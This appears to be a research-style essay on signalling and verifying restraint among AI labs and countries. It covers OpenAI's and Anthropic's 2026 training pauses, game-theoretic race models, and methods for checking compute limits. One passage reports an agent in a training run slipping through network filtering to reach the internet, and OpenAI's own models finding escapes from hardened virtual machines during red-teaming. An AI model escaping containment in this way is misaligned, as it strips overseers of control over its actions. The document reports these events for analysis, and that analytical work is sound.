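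A model release can also mislead rivals about when the training took place. OpenAI was already testing GPT-6 Astra's abilities in early August, so it had done much of the training by then. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training, and by 11 September it had launched Astra. A suspicious rival could have concluded from the launch that the pause was a sham.

High test scores are uncertain evidence too. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data may have included test material, so it built a new test from more recently disclosed flaws. A rival that saw only the perfect score might have overestimated the model and the training behind it.

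The best-known dispute over AI training costs concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of the model's official training at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Anyone who compared this figure with an American lab's whole research budget could suspect concealment or fear a huge gain in efficiency, but much of the gap came from counting different things. A low figure would also be weak evidence that a lab was complying with a training limit, because honest labs and cheats would both want to report one.

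**Safety claims and documents.** A lab can make a safety claim sincerely and still be wrong. In August OpenAI described new controls meant to prevent a single compromised workload from reaching the internet by itself. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network filtering and reached a public chatbot service. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

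The failure is weak evidence that the August assurances were made in bad faith, though a rival might decide from it that they had been empty. A lab that believed its own assurances could have suffered the same failure. OpenAI also stopped the run and published what had gone wrong, which a lab trying to deceive its rivals would have been less likely to do.

Labs often publish safety documents after the claims they support. On 1 September OpenAI reported that Astra did not try to attack the surrounding security systems in a set of decoy tests. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried in 56 percent of them when its usual safeguards were off. OpenAI promised more detail at launch in the system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. If a card is late, the lab may be hiding a poor result or may have finished the model before the paperwork. Google published the model card for Gemini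 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing an experimental version in March 2025. One such delay reveals little, but it would be more suspicious from a lab that had always published on time.

Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs. Labs often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In September 2026 an American advisory accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. The accusation is about whose model a company copied and whether it had permission, so the defence may be true without answering it.

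Evidence of distillation varies widely in strength. A model that sounds like a rival's may have learned from text that the rival's users posted online. Thousands of accounts sending coordinated questions would be much harder to explain innocently, but only the company that runs the targeted model can see those accounts, so others must take its word. Distillation can also cause a false alarm about training limits, because a lab that catches up quickly by copying answers may look as if it has secretly trained a much larger model.

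### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed its training twice between July and October 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the first slowdown, and its later reports describe the second. The second was broader than the first, which mainly concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

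| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did, by its own account |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 18 August | Announced the pause and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run but held back some smaller experimental ones |
| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an agent reached the internet |
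| About 25 September | Paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| 23 October | Announced that training had resumed |

"Two-week pause" describes OpenAI's first slowdown poorly, because smaller-scale training continued while the largest run was on hold, and many Astra workloads were still on hold after the two weeks ended. A rival could conclude that OpenAI had stopped for two weeks, for longer or not at all, depending on which work it counted.

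The company also gave more than one reason for the pause. *Path to Astra* says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave OpenAI time to strengthen its training systems. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune, the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level.

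These reasons are compatible, but a rival would draw different conclusions from each. If OpenAI was following its own rule, rivals could expect it to pause whenever a model reached the threshold. If it was reacting to a break-in, they could expect a pause only after something went wrong.

In either case OpenAI had a private reason to stop, because agents it could not contain were a danger to the company itself. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will slow down to fix its own systems, but much weaker evidence that it would keep a promise to its rivals when its systems were working well and cheating would benefit it.

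The cause of the September pause was also unclear to anyone who relied on a single news story. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of agents' conduct on federal websites. IANS, quoting the company's incident report, connected it to the network gap of 20 September. Condon also quoted OpenAI as saying it would not resume training until it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Only OpenAI could judge whether it had met that condition, so no rival could predict when training would restart.

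Training had resumed by 23 October, after OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its own models to attack the new defences, and that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. These embarrassing details support the company's account, because a lab that had stopped for some other reason and used safety as a cover would have had fewer such findings and less reason to publish them.

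Rivals could hardly have confirmed either pause from outside. OpenAI was short of capacity for customers in September, so it could have used the chips freed by a pause to serve them. Its data centres might then have used as much electricity as before, and a rival that relied on electricity readings could have wrongly accused OpenAI of lying about the pause.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

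### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the pause would last at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

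This makes the delay a better sign of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed incidents. If the account is accurate, Anthropic is also giving up a lot. Amodei notes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab with a three-month lead would lose half of it by delaying six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment.

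Outsiders did not know the lab's original schedule. A rival can see, at most, that a run has not started, and cannot tell when it would otherwise have started. A lab that was waiting for chips or had fallen behind in its research could announce the same six-week delay and give the same reason.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 17 percent chance that Anthropic will break a shared limit. If a lab planning to cheat is half as likely to announce such a delay as one planning to comply, the announcement lowers the rival's estimate to 9 percent. If the rival can also confirm the staff transfers, and a lab planning to cheat is only a tenth as likely to both announce the delay and transfer the staff, the estimate falls to 2 percent. If the rival can't confirm the transfers, it has only the company's word for them, and most of the further drop from 9 to 2 percent disappears.

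Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but writes that at other times it does not. In other cases, circumstances force its decisions in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. A rival that attributes every sacrifice to good character will sometimes be wrong.

The delay also does not show how Anthropic would respond to what its rivals do. Anthropic made the decision unilaterally, and Amodei wrote in September that democratic countries could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. A rival that believed the announcement could match the delay or use the six weeks to catch up. A more convincing sign of restraint is therefore also more useful to a greedy rival deciding when to race.

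OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared on the same day as Amodei's essay and proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. This may mean that the two labs were moving towards an agreement, or that neither wanted the other to look more responsible.

### Delays with no safety motive

Models are also delayed for reasons unrelated to restraint. Delays at Google, Meta and xAI have been attributed to disappointing performance or infrastructure problems. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is holding a model back because it is weak or because it is dangerous, since either way the model doesn't appear on the expected date.

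Each lab also has reasons to misdescribe the cause of a delay. If a model disappoints its makers, "safety" may sound better to customers and investors than "it doesn't work yet". A lab with a real safety concern might prefer to blame infrastructure to avoid alarming regulators. An admission of poor performance is more believable, because the lab has less to gain from inventing it. But it gives rivals no reason to expect restraint, and a lab that has fallen behind may be about to spend more to catch up.

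Sometimes the government causes the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. Neither case shows how much restraint the company would have chosen on its own. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That statement is useful to rivals because it came from an outside party with its own knowledge of the events.

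A late release may also hide continued progress. A lab can withhold a model from the public while its own researchers use it to build the next one. Its rivals would see fewer releases and might relax, even though the lab had not slowed down.

### Clauses that respond to a rival's conduct

Misreading a rival could lead a lab to weaken its safety measures as well as to resume racing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

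Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership decides whether these conditions are met, with recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee. OpenAI would therefore be judging a rival's conduct while standing to benefit from looser requirements. The clause does not specify what evidence would count as rigorous confirmation, or give the accused developer a chance to reply first. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and it could use that revision to say more about evidence.

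Rivals can fairly easily test a released model's capabilities, but not its safeguards. They can find out whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but they cannot see account monitoring or the company's internal controls, and may assume that these do not exist.

This could weaken both sides. Suppose two labs each have safeguards at level 10 and follow a similar clause, which lets each go down to one level above the other. Each underestimates the other's safeguards by two levels. Lab A thinks B is at 8 and lowers its own safeguards to 9. B then thinks A is at 7 and moves to 8, after which A thinks B is at 6 and moves to 7. Throughout, each believes it is the more careful lab. Each step may also seem too small to increase the overall risk meaningfully, so the condition on overall risk might not stop the decline.

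The duty to announce a change is probably the best protection in the clause. It makes a private suspicion public, so an innocent rival can provide evidence of its safeguards before any are weakened further.

In February 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic rolled back a promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections. The change did not depend on a sign that any particular rival had misbehaved. Anthropic had stopped relying on the others to pause as well, much as a hunter in a stag hunt might stop relying on the rest of the party.

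Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. A rival that judged Anthropic by its written policy would have expected less restraint after February than Anthropic later announced.

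## Models of an AI race with hidden or delayed moves

Rivals may learn of a pause late or not at all, and a lab's newest AI model usually stays hidden until launch. Three economic models from the second half of 2026 are about how such delays affect restraint. They cover learning late that a rival has stopped, learning late that it has sped up, and the time a country has to respond to a secret breach.

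### When nobody notices that a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms with these preferences might still never stop.

In one model, two firms develop a technology at constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

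If the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other does, as in a stag hunt. When each can see the other's decision immediately, both stop, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and prefer to stop too.

Now suppose a rival learns that a firm has stopped racing only after a random delay. The news is always true, but until it arrives, the rival can't tell whether the firm has stopped. Meanwhile, the stopped firm falls behind and remains exposed to a disaster the rival may cause.

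In the paper's numerical example, disaster strikes after one period of racing on average. Per unit of current profit, a joint stop is worth 10 and endless racing 1.18. Stopping alone is worth 0.74 if the rival never finds out. If the news arrives at an average rate of ω per period, stopping first is worth

0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35).

This matches the 1.18 from endless racing when ω is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 periods. If news is slower than that, neither firm gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it hears of the stop. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain, but there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. If news is faster, every equilibrium ends the race, although each firm would still like the other to stop first. The resulting overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the average delay.

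The delay limit is as long as 15 periods because the example assumes a high disaster rate. A joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as endless racing, so even a small chance that the rival hears in time justifies stopping. If the disaster rate fell from 1 to 0.6 per period, the longest tolerable delay would fall from 15 periods to 7.

### Why faster news can prevent an early stop

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational and so would stop under the right conditions. It falls into three zones:

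- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the maximum chance of this falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also gives a firm more reason to break an agreement to stop together. The firm can keep developing past the agreed date until it has confirmation that its rival stopped. This precaution carries little risk when news is fast, but it is dangerous when news is slow, because disaster may strike before confirmation arrives.

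Suppose trust is 8.3 percent. If the average delay is 3.3 periods, waiting for confirmation costs 5.56 against a rational rival and saves 0.44 against one that never stops. The expected cost is 0.46 and the expected saving 0.40, so the firm stops as agreed. If the average delay is one period, the expected cost drops to 0.26 and the firm waits. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops. The paper's formulas give these thresholds:

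| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result with 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 periods | 7.3% | 25.9% | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| 1 period | 12.2% | 11.1% | Both race forever |
| 0.33 periods | 23.9% | 6.8% | A firm is willing to stop first |

At this level of trust, the early stop disappears when the average delay falls below about 2.3 periods, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 periods. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave two distrustful labs worse off, while a large one would help them. If trust is below 4.7 percent, stopping first is not worthwhile however quickly news arrives.

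Reaching the high-trust zone also doesn't guarantee that the race will end. In the last row, the probability that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 66 percent. If trust were 25 percent instead, that maximum would be 5 percent.

### Racing and pacing when firms can change speed

A firm that can stop only once cannot retaliate or forgive. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the capabilities of a firm at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge. A firm can race at full speed or keep its capabilities level with safety knowledge.

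The outcome depends on the disaster rate, the rate α at which racing raises a firm's own profit, the rate β at which it lowers the rival's profit, and the fraction *g* of full speed at which safety advances during racing. Suppose that α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.3 a year, *g* is one half, and the disaster rate is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety.

| Disaster rate | Equilibria |
|---|---|
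| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 10% a year | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 10% to 25% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α, or 25% a year | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

When the disaster rate is below 10 percent, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Between 10 and 25 percent, both would prefer pacing together, but a firm that slows down alone loses its position and still faces the danger from its rival's racing. Above 25 percent, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. When the disaster rate grows with the distance from safety, the paper replaces it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

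Labs that disagree about the danger could therefore disagree about which game they are playing. A lab that puts the risk at 5 percent sees no gain from mutual restraint, while one that puts it at 15 percent sees a gain that depends on what its rival does.

The pacing equilibrium also recovers from departures, much as contrite tit-for-tat does. If one firm gets slightly ahead, it slows down while the other races to catch up, and then both pace themselves. But if the leader is too far ahead of safety, it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. Grim trigger can also sustain pacing in the middle range, but only because neither firm in the model ever misreads the other's speed.

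### Capabilities hidden until deployment

In an extension of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time until deployment. A firm that races throughout a hidden period of length *L* builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If *g* is one half, six months of secrecy give it a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. Its rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

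With a constant disaster rate λ and a discount rate *r*, secret racing followed by open racing is worth

1/*a* − (1/*a* − 1/*b*)e^(−*aL*),

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ. Joint pacing is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)], or 6.67 if *r* is 0.25 a year. At a disaster rate of 12 percent, cheating is worth 5.88 if deployment is immediate and 6.76 if it takes a year, so a one-year lag destroys the agreement. The longest lag that joint pacing survives rises quickly with the danger:

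| Disaster rate | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 11% a year | 5 months |
| 12% a year | 11 months |
| 15% a year | 2.4 years |
| 20% a year | 5.9 years |
| 25% a year or more | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when firms have only a little to gain from pacing. Joint racing is an equilibrium however long the lag is, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment.

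### The response window and the agreement clock

Even prompt disclosure helps only if the other side still has time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that agree to pause development for up to 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets 81 percent of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes. The leader's response window is those 12 months minus any delay in restarting its programme.

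The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan derives the payoffs by assuming that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, with control split equally unless one country advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, while advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

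If inspectors detect a breach within the response window, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. With a detection probability *q*, a breach does not pay if

3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* ≤ 2.5,

which requires *q* to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. Detection can be this unlikely because a country that gets caught loses far more than it stood to gain. But deterrence is not the same as protection. If a country cheated anyway, through miscalculation or a change of leadership, its breach would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

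Reducing that figure to 10 percent would require monitoring that produces about 0.19 findings a month during a breach. Monitoring at that intensity would lower each country's payoff by 5.2 in the example, while a mutual pause raises it by only 1.5 compared with racing. Even if the countries put the whole gain into monitoring, a breach at the start would succeed 51 percent of the time.

The time available to detect a breach also shrinks during the pause. Neither country's capabilities change, but computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme launched later would catch up faster. Catching the same 32 percent of breaches takes more intensive monitoring as the pause goes on.

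| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring cost | Value of the pause after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the countries stop supporting the agreement once the pause is worth less than that. This happens at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months.

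That date is not a forecast. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Changing one assumption at a time can move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement has support |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
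| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never has support |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and its own research drives all its progress | Never has support |
| Catastrophe risks come from Gan's own simulation | 10.4, with no support before month 6.1 |

In the last case, racing from the start carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader would rather tolerate a breach than join such a race, so its threat to restart the race isn't credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous.

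The definition of a successful breach is also an assumption. In Gan's simulation, a follower can overtake the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6. The breach benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The general argument that growing computing power shortens the time to respond is much more secure than the date.

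### Is an AI race a repeated game?

Retaliation and forgiveness are possible only if there is a later round, and some models of AI competition have none. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure. Under this formula, though, two equal countries gain from slowing down together only if ψ exceeds 1. Otherwise, any joint benefit has to come from a lower risk of catastrophe, which the formula leaves out.

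Roussel and colleagues also model a single choice, but they consider a sequence of moves more realistic, with superintelligence becoming more likely over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a short sequence in which one state tries to signal that it would not abuse a decisive advantage, hoping to avoid a preventive attack by a rival that fears it would. If the rival does not attack, the first state gains the advantage, and the rival has no later round in which to punish a broken promise.

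Gan's game lies in between. A country can either respond to a breach in time or suffer its effects permanently, and each review of the agreement is a separate game. Gan does not solve the game with repeated renewals but notes that a longer future could make cooperation easier. The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is the closest of these to a true repeated game because firms can always change speed, but a secret lead can still be permanent.

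*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of two blocs to compare agreements by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race. If the improvement is small, the other bloc can respond in the next round and the logic of repeated games applies, but if it is large, any response may come too late to matter.

By this standard, an AI race can start as a repeated game and later stop being one. At the start of Gan's pause, a country that reviews the evidence monthly has about twelve chances to catch a breach in time, but by month 24 it has five or six. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect any regime of mutual deterrence over AI to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

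### The missing price of false alarms

Gan assumes that every finding of a breach is public and true. In *Racing to Ruin*, silence can be misleading, but news of a stop is always accurate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn each other's exact capabilities after a delay. The single-choice models have no stage at which a party could misread a move, and *Demonstrating Restraint* is about what a state intends to do with its lead, not doubtful evidence of a breach. So none of these AI models quantifies the harm from a false alarm. Gan expects that false findings could make agreement harder but leaves them to a richer model.

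An addition to Gan's example suggests how much harder false findings make it to sustain a pause. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a false finding ends the pause even though both countries are complying. Before monitoring costs, compliance is then worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0, or 2.35. Because compliance is worth less, deterring a breach requires a 39 percent chance of detection instead of 32 percent. After monitoring costs, the pause is worth 1.25 at the start, down from 1.64.

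If the chance of a false finding exceeds about 16 percent, the countries do no better than they would by racing, even at the start. At a false alarm rate of 2 percent a month, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 22 percent.

Older models account for false alarms. In Green and Porter's model, cartels accept needless price wars to deter cheating, and in Weissenberger's, an inspector weighs false challenges against missed violations. But neither model includes growing capabilities or a lead that lasts. A model of AI restraint would need both, because a false alarm might start a race that nobody can safely stop.

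### People and language models in the same race

In the race experiment described earlier, players saw every move exactly, so its results concern how people respond to a rival's actual moves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Pairs of players chose between Safe and Unsafe, which was faster but riskier, in a race that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a setback risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and one who chose it less often faced a proportionally lower risk.

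The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about rivalry are less certain because the analyses behind them, which covered 2,888 choices, were exploratory.

The clearest pattern was that players responded in kind. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 1.8 to 1.9. A false report of unsafe conduct might have a similar effect if players believed it.

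The evidence that falling behind drove unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

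The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to take risks. Only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was losing badly risked no setback by choosing Unsafe. In a real race, a lab that is behind could still cause or suffer a catastrophe.

An evolutionary model in the same study compared four simple strategies. Always playing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was tit-for-tat.

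*Humans Are More Diverse* tested whether seven language models understood the game, then had them play it. Models that recalled the rules well sometimes lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Supplying the correct arithmetic or relabelling the answers could change their later moves, although the game was the same. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play also responded differently to rivals and to being ahead or behind. Their choices are therefore poor evidence of what labs would do, but they give labs reason to be cautious about letting a language model judge a rival's conduct.

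### How far forgiveness carries over

Gan's payoffs seem to leave a lot of room for forgiveness. The generosity bound is the smaller of two terms. One is (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68 percent, which is the share of breaches that can go unanswered without making cheating worthwhile. The other is 63 percent, so if patient players repeated the game, a country could forgive more than six breaches in ten. With the standard payoffs, the limit is one in three.

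But the bound only ensures that the rival does not profit from cheating, and doesn't account for what the victim loses. A forgiving player in a repeated game gets the sucker's payoff for a round and can then recover, while a country that lets a real breach pass in Gan's game permanently gets 0.6 instead of 2.5.

Waiting for a second sign also requires much more monitoring when the response window is short. To have a 32 percent chance of two separate findings within 12 months, the countries would need three times as much monitoring as for the same chance of one. This would lower each country's payoff by 2.6, again more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. Labs could still be lenient about minor breaches, but for a possible breakout they would need the first finding to be strong enough to act on.

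There may also be too few rounds to learn a rival's habits. Up to month 18.9, Gan's countries would have 18 monthly reviews or six quarterly ones. They could calculate roughly when support for the agreement would end, which could lead to the breakdown in cooperation seen in experiments with a known last round. Gan's agreement avoids this problem only because each review is a separate game.

The standard repeated game has the same stakes in every round, but the stakes in an AI race probably rise. In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts. The second half of that progress takes only about three months but carries three quarters of the risk. A rival could comply while cheating would gain it little, earn a reputation for honesty, and then cheat when the gain is largest. If the temptation payoff rises from the standard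 5 to 6 and the other payoffs stay the same, no rate of forgiveness is safe. A forgiveness rate that was safe at the start of an agreement could therefore become dangerous later, and Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time.

Most of these models also have only two players. With perfect observation, the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, because each knows that the others will see it stop. But misreadings become more common as the number of labs grows. If each lab has a 2 percent chance a month of wrongly suspecting each rival, two labs have at least one false alarm in 4 percent of months and five labs in 33 percent. If all the labs respond by racing again, this also punishes labs that nobody suspected.

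More players can also reduce the gain from restraint. In the multiplayer version of the race game, five companies that always play Safe expect 18.2 points each over nine rounds, compared with 27.2 for five that always play Unsafe and suffer no setback. Mutual safety is therefore better only if constant Unsafe play carries a setback risk above 33 percent. With two companies, the threshold is 13 percent.

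## Checking compute, training and safety claims

In Gan's model, countries that spend more on monitoring catch more breaches. Real monitoring methods each cover only part of what a rival does, so a rival can cheat in the parts they miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to break a rule on large-scale training. A lab could describe a declared run falsely, declare a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices, secretly use a data centre that inspectors know about, or use one that they don't. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of secret runs in known data centres but only 20 percent in hidden ones, a careful cheat would use a hidden one, and the agreement's effective detection rate would be 20 percent.

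### Finding data centres and chips

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure facilities by how many H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) they could hold. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs an array of cooling towers that looks out of place beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

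Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

Whether these methods are good enough depends on where the parties set the training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above totals ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster would need this long to reach each limit:

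| Size of hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 10 months |

Satellites could help enforce the higher limit, since breaking it would require a very large site. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, though they cannot rule out that someone could do it. At the lower limit, a cluster too small for satellites to recognise could finish a forbidden training run in a month.

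If an agreement requires every party to declare its large data centres, an honest lab will rarely leave one out. A photograph of an undeclared site is then fairly strong evidence of a breach, though a photograph of a declared site is as ambiguous as it would be without the agreement.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, partly because many small sites might be able to train a model together. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and three companies make the fast memory they need. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work, enough for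 ten clusters of 100,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't always reveal where it is.

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot watch a site continuously. Inspectors would find missing or extra chips but could not tell whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

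Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling, because the network may just be slow. A fast reply is hard to fake unless someone has extracted the key and put it in another device.

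### Checking what a cluster computes

A lab can show that a known data centre has not hosted a forbidden run by accounting for its chips' time. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors verify what the chips did for 95 percent of a 30-day month. The other 5 percent is 360,000 chip-hours, enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is half of the 10²⁴ limit, so the lab passes. After two such months, the unexplained time could be just enough for a forbidden run.

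Verifying the 95 percent is the difficult part. Inspectors could rerun random samples of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results. Reruns of honest work can differ slightly because AI chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so inspectors who use too strict a test will accuse honest labs. A cheating lab might also design code and data that pass the partial rerun while hiding other work.

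*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A device would turn this traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The lab would later have to show that its declared work produced exactly that traffic. Inspectors would still have to ensure that nobody carried data in or out on a disk.

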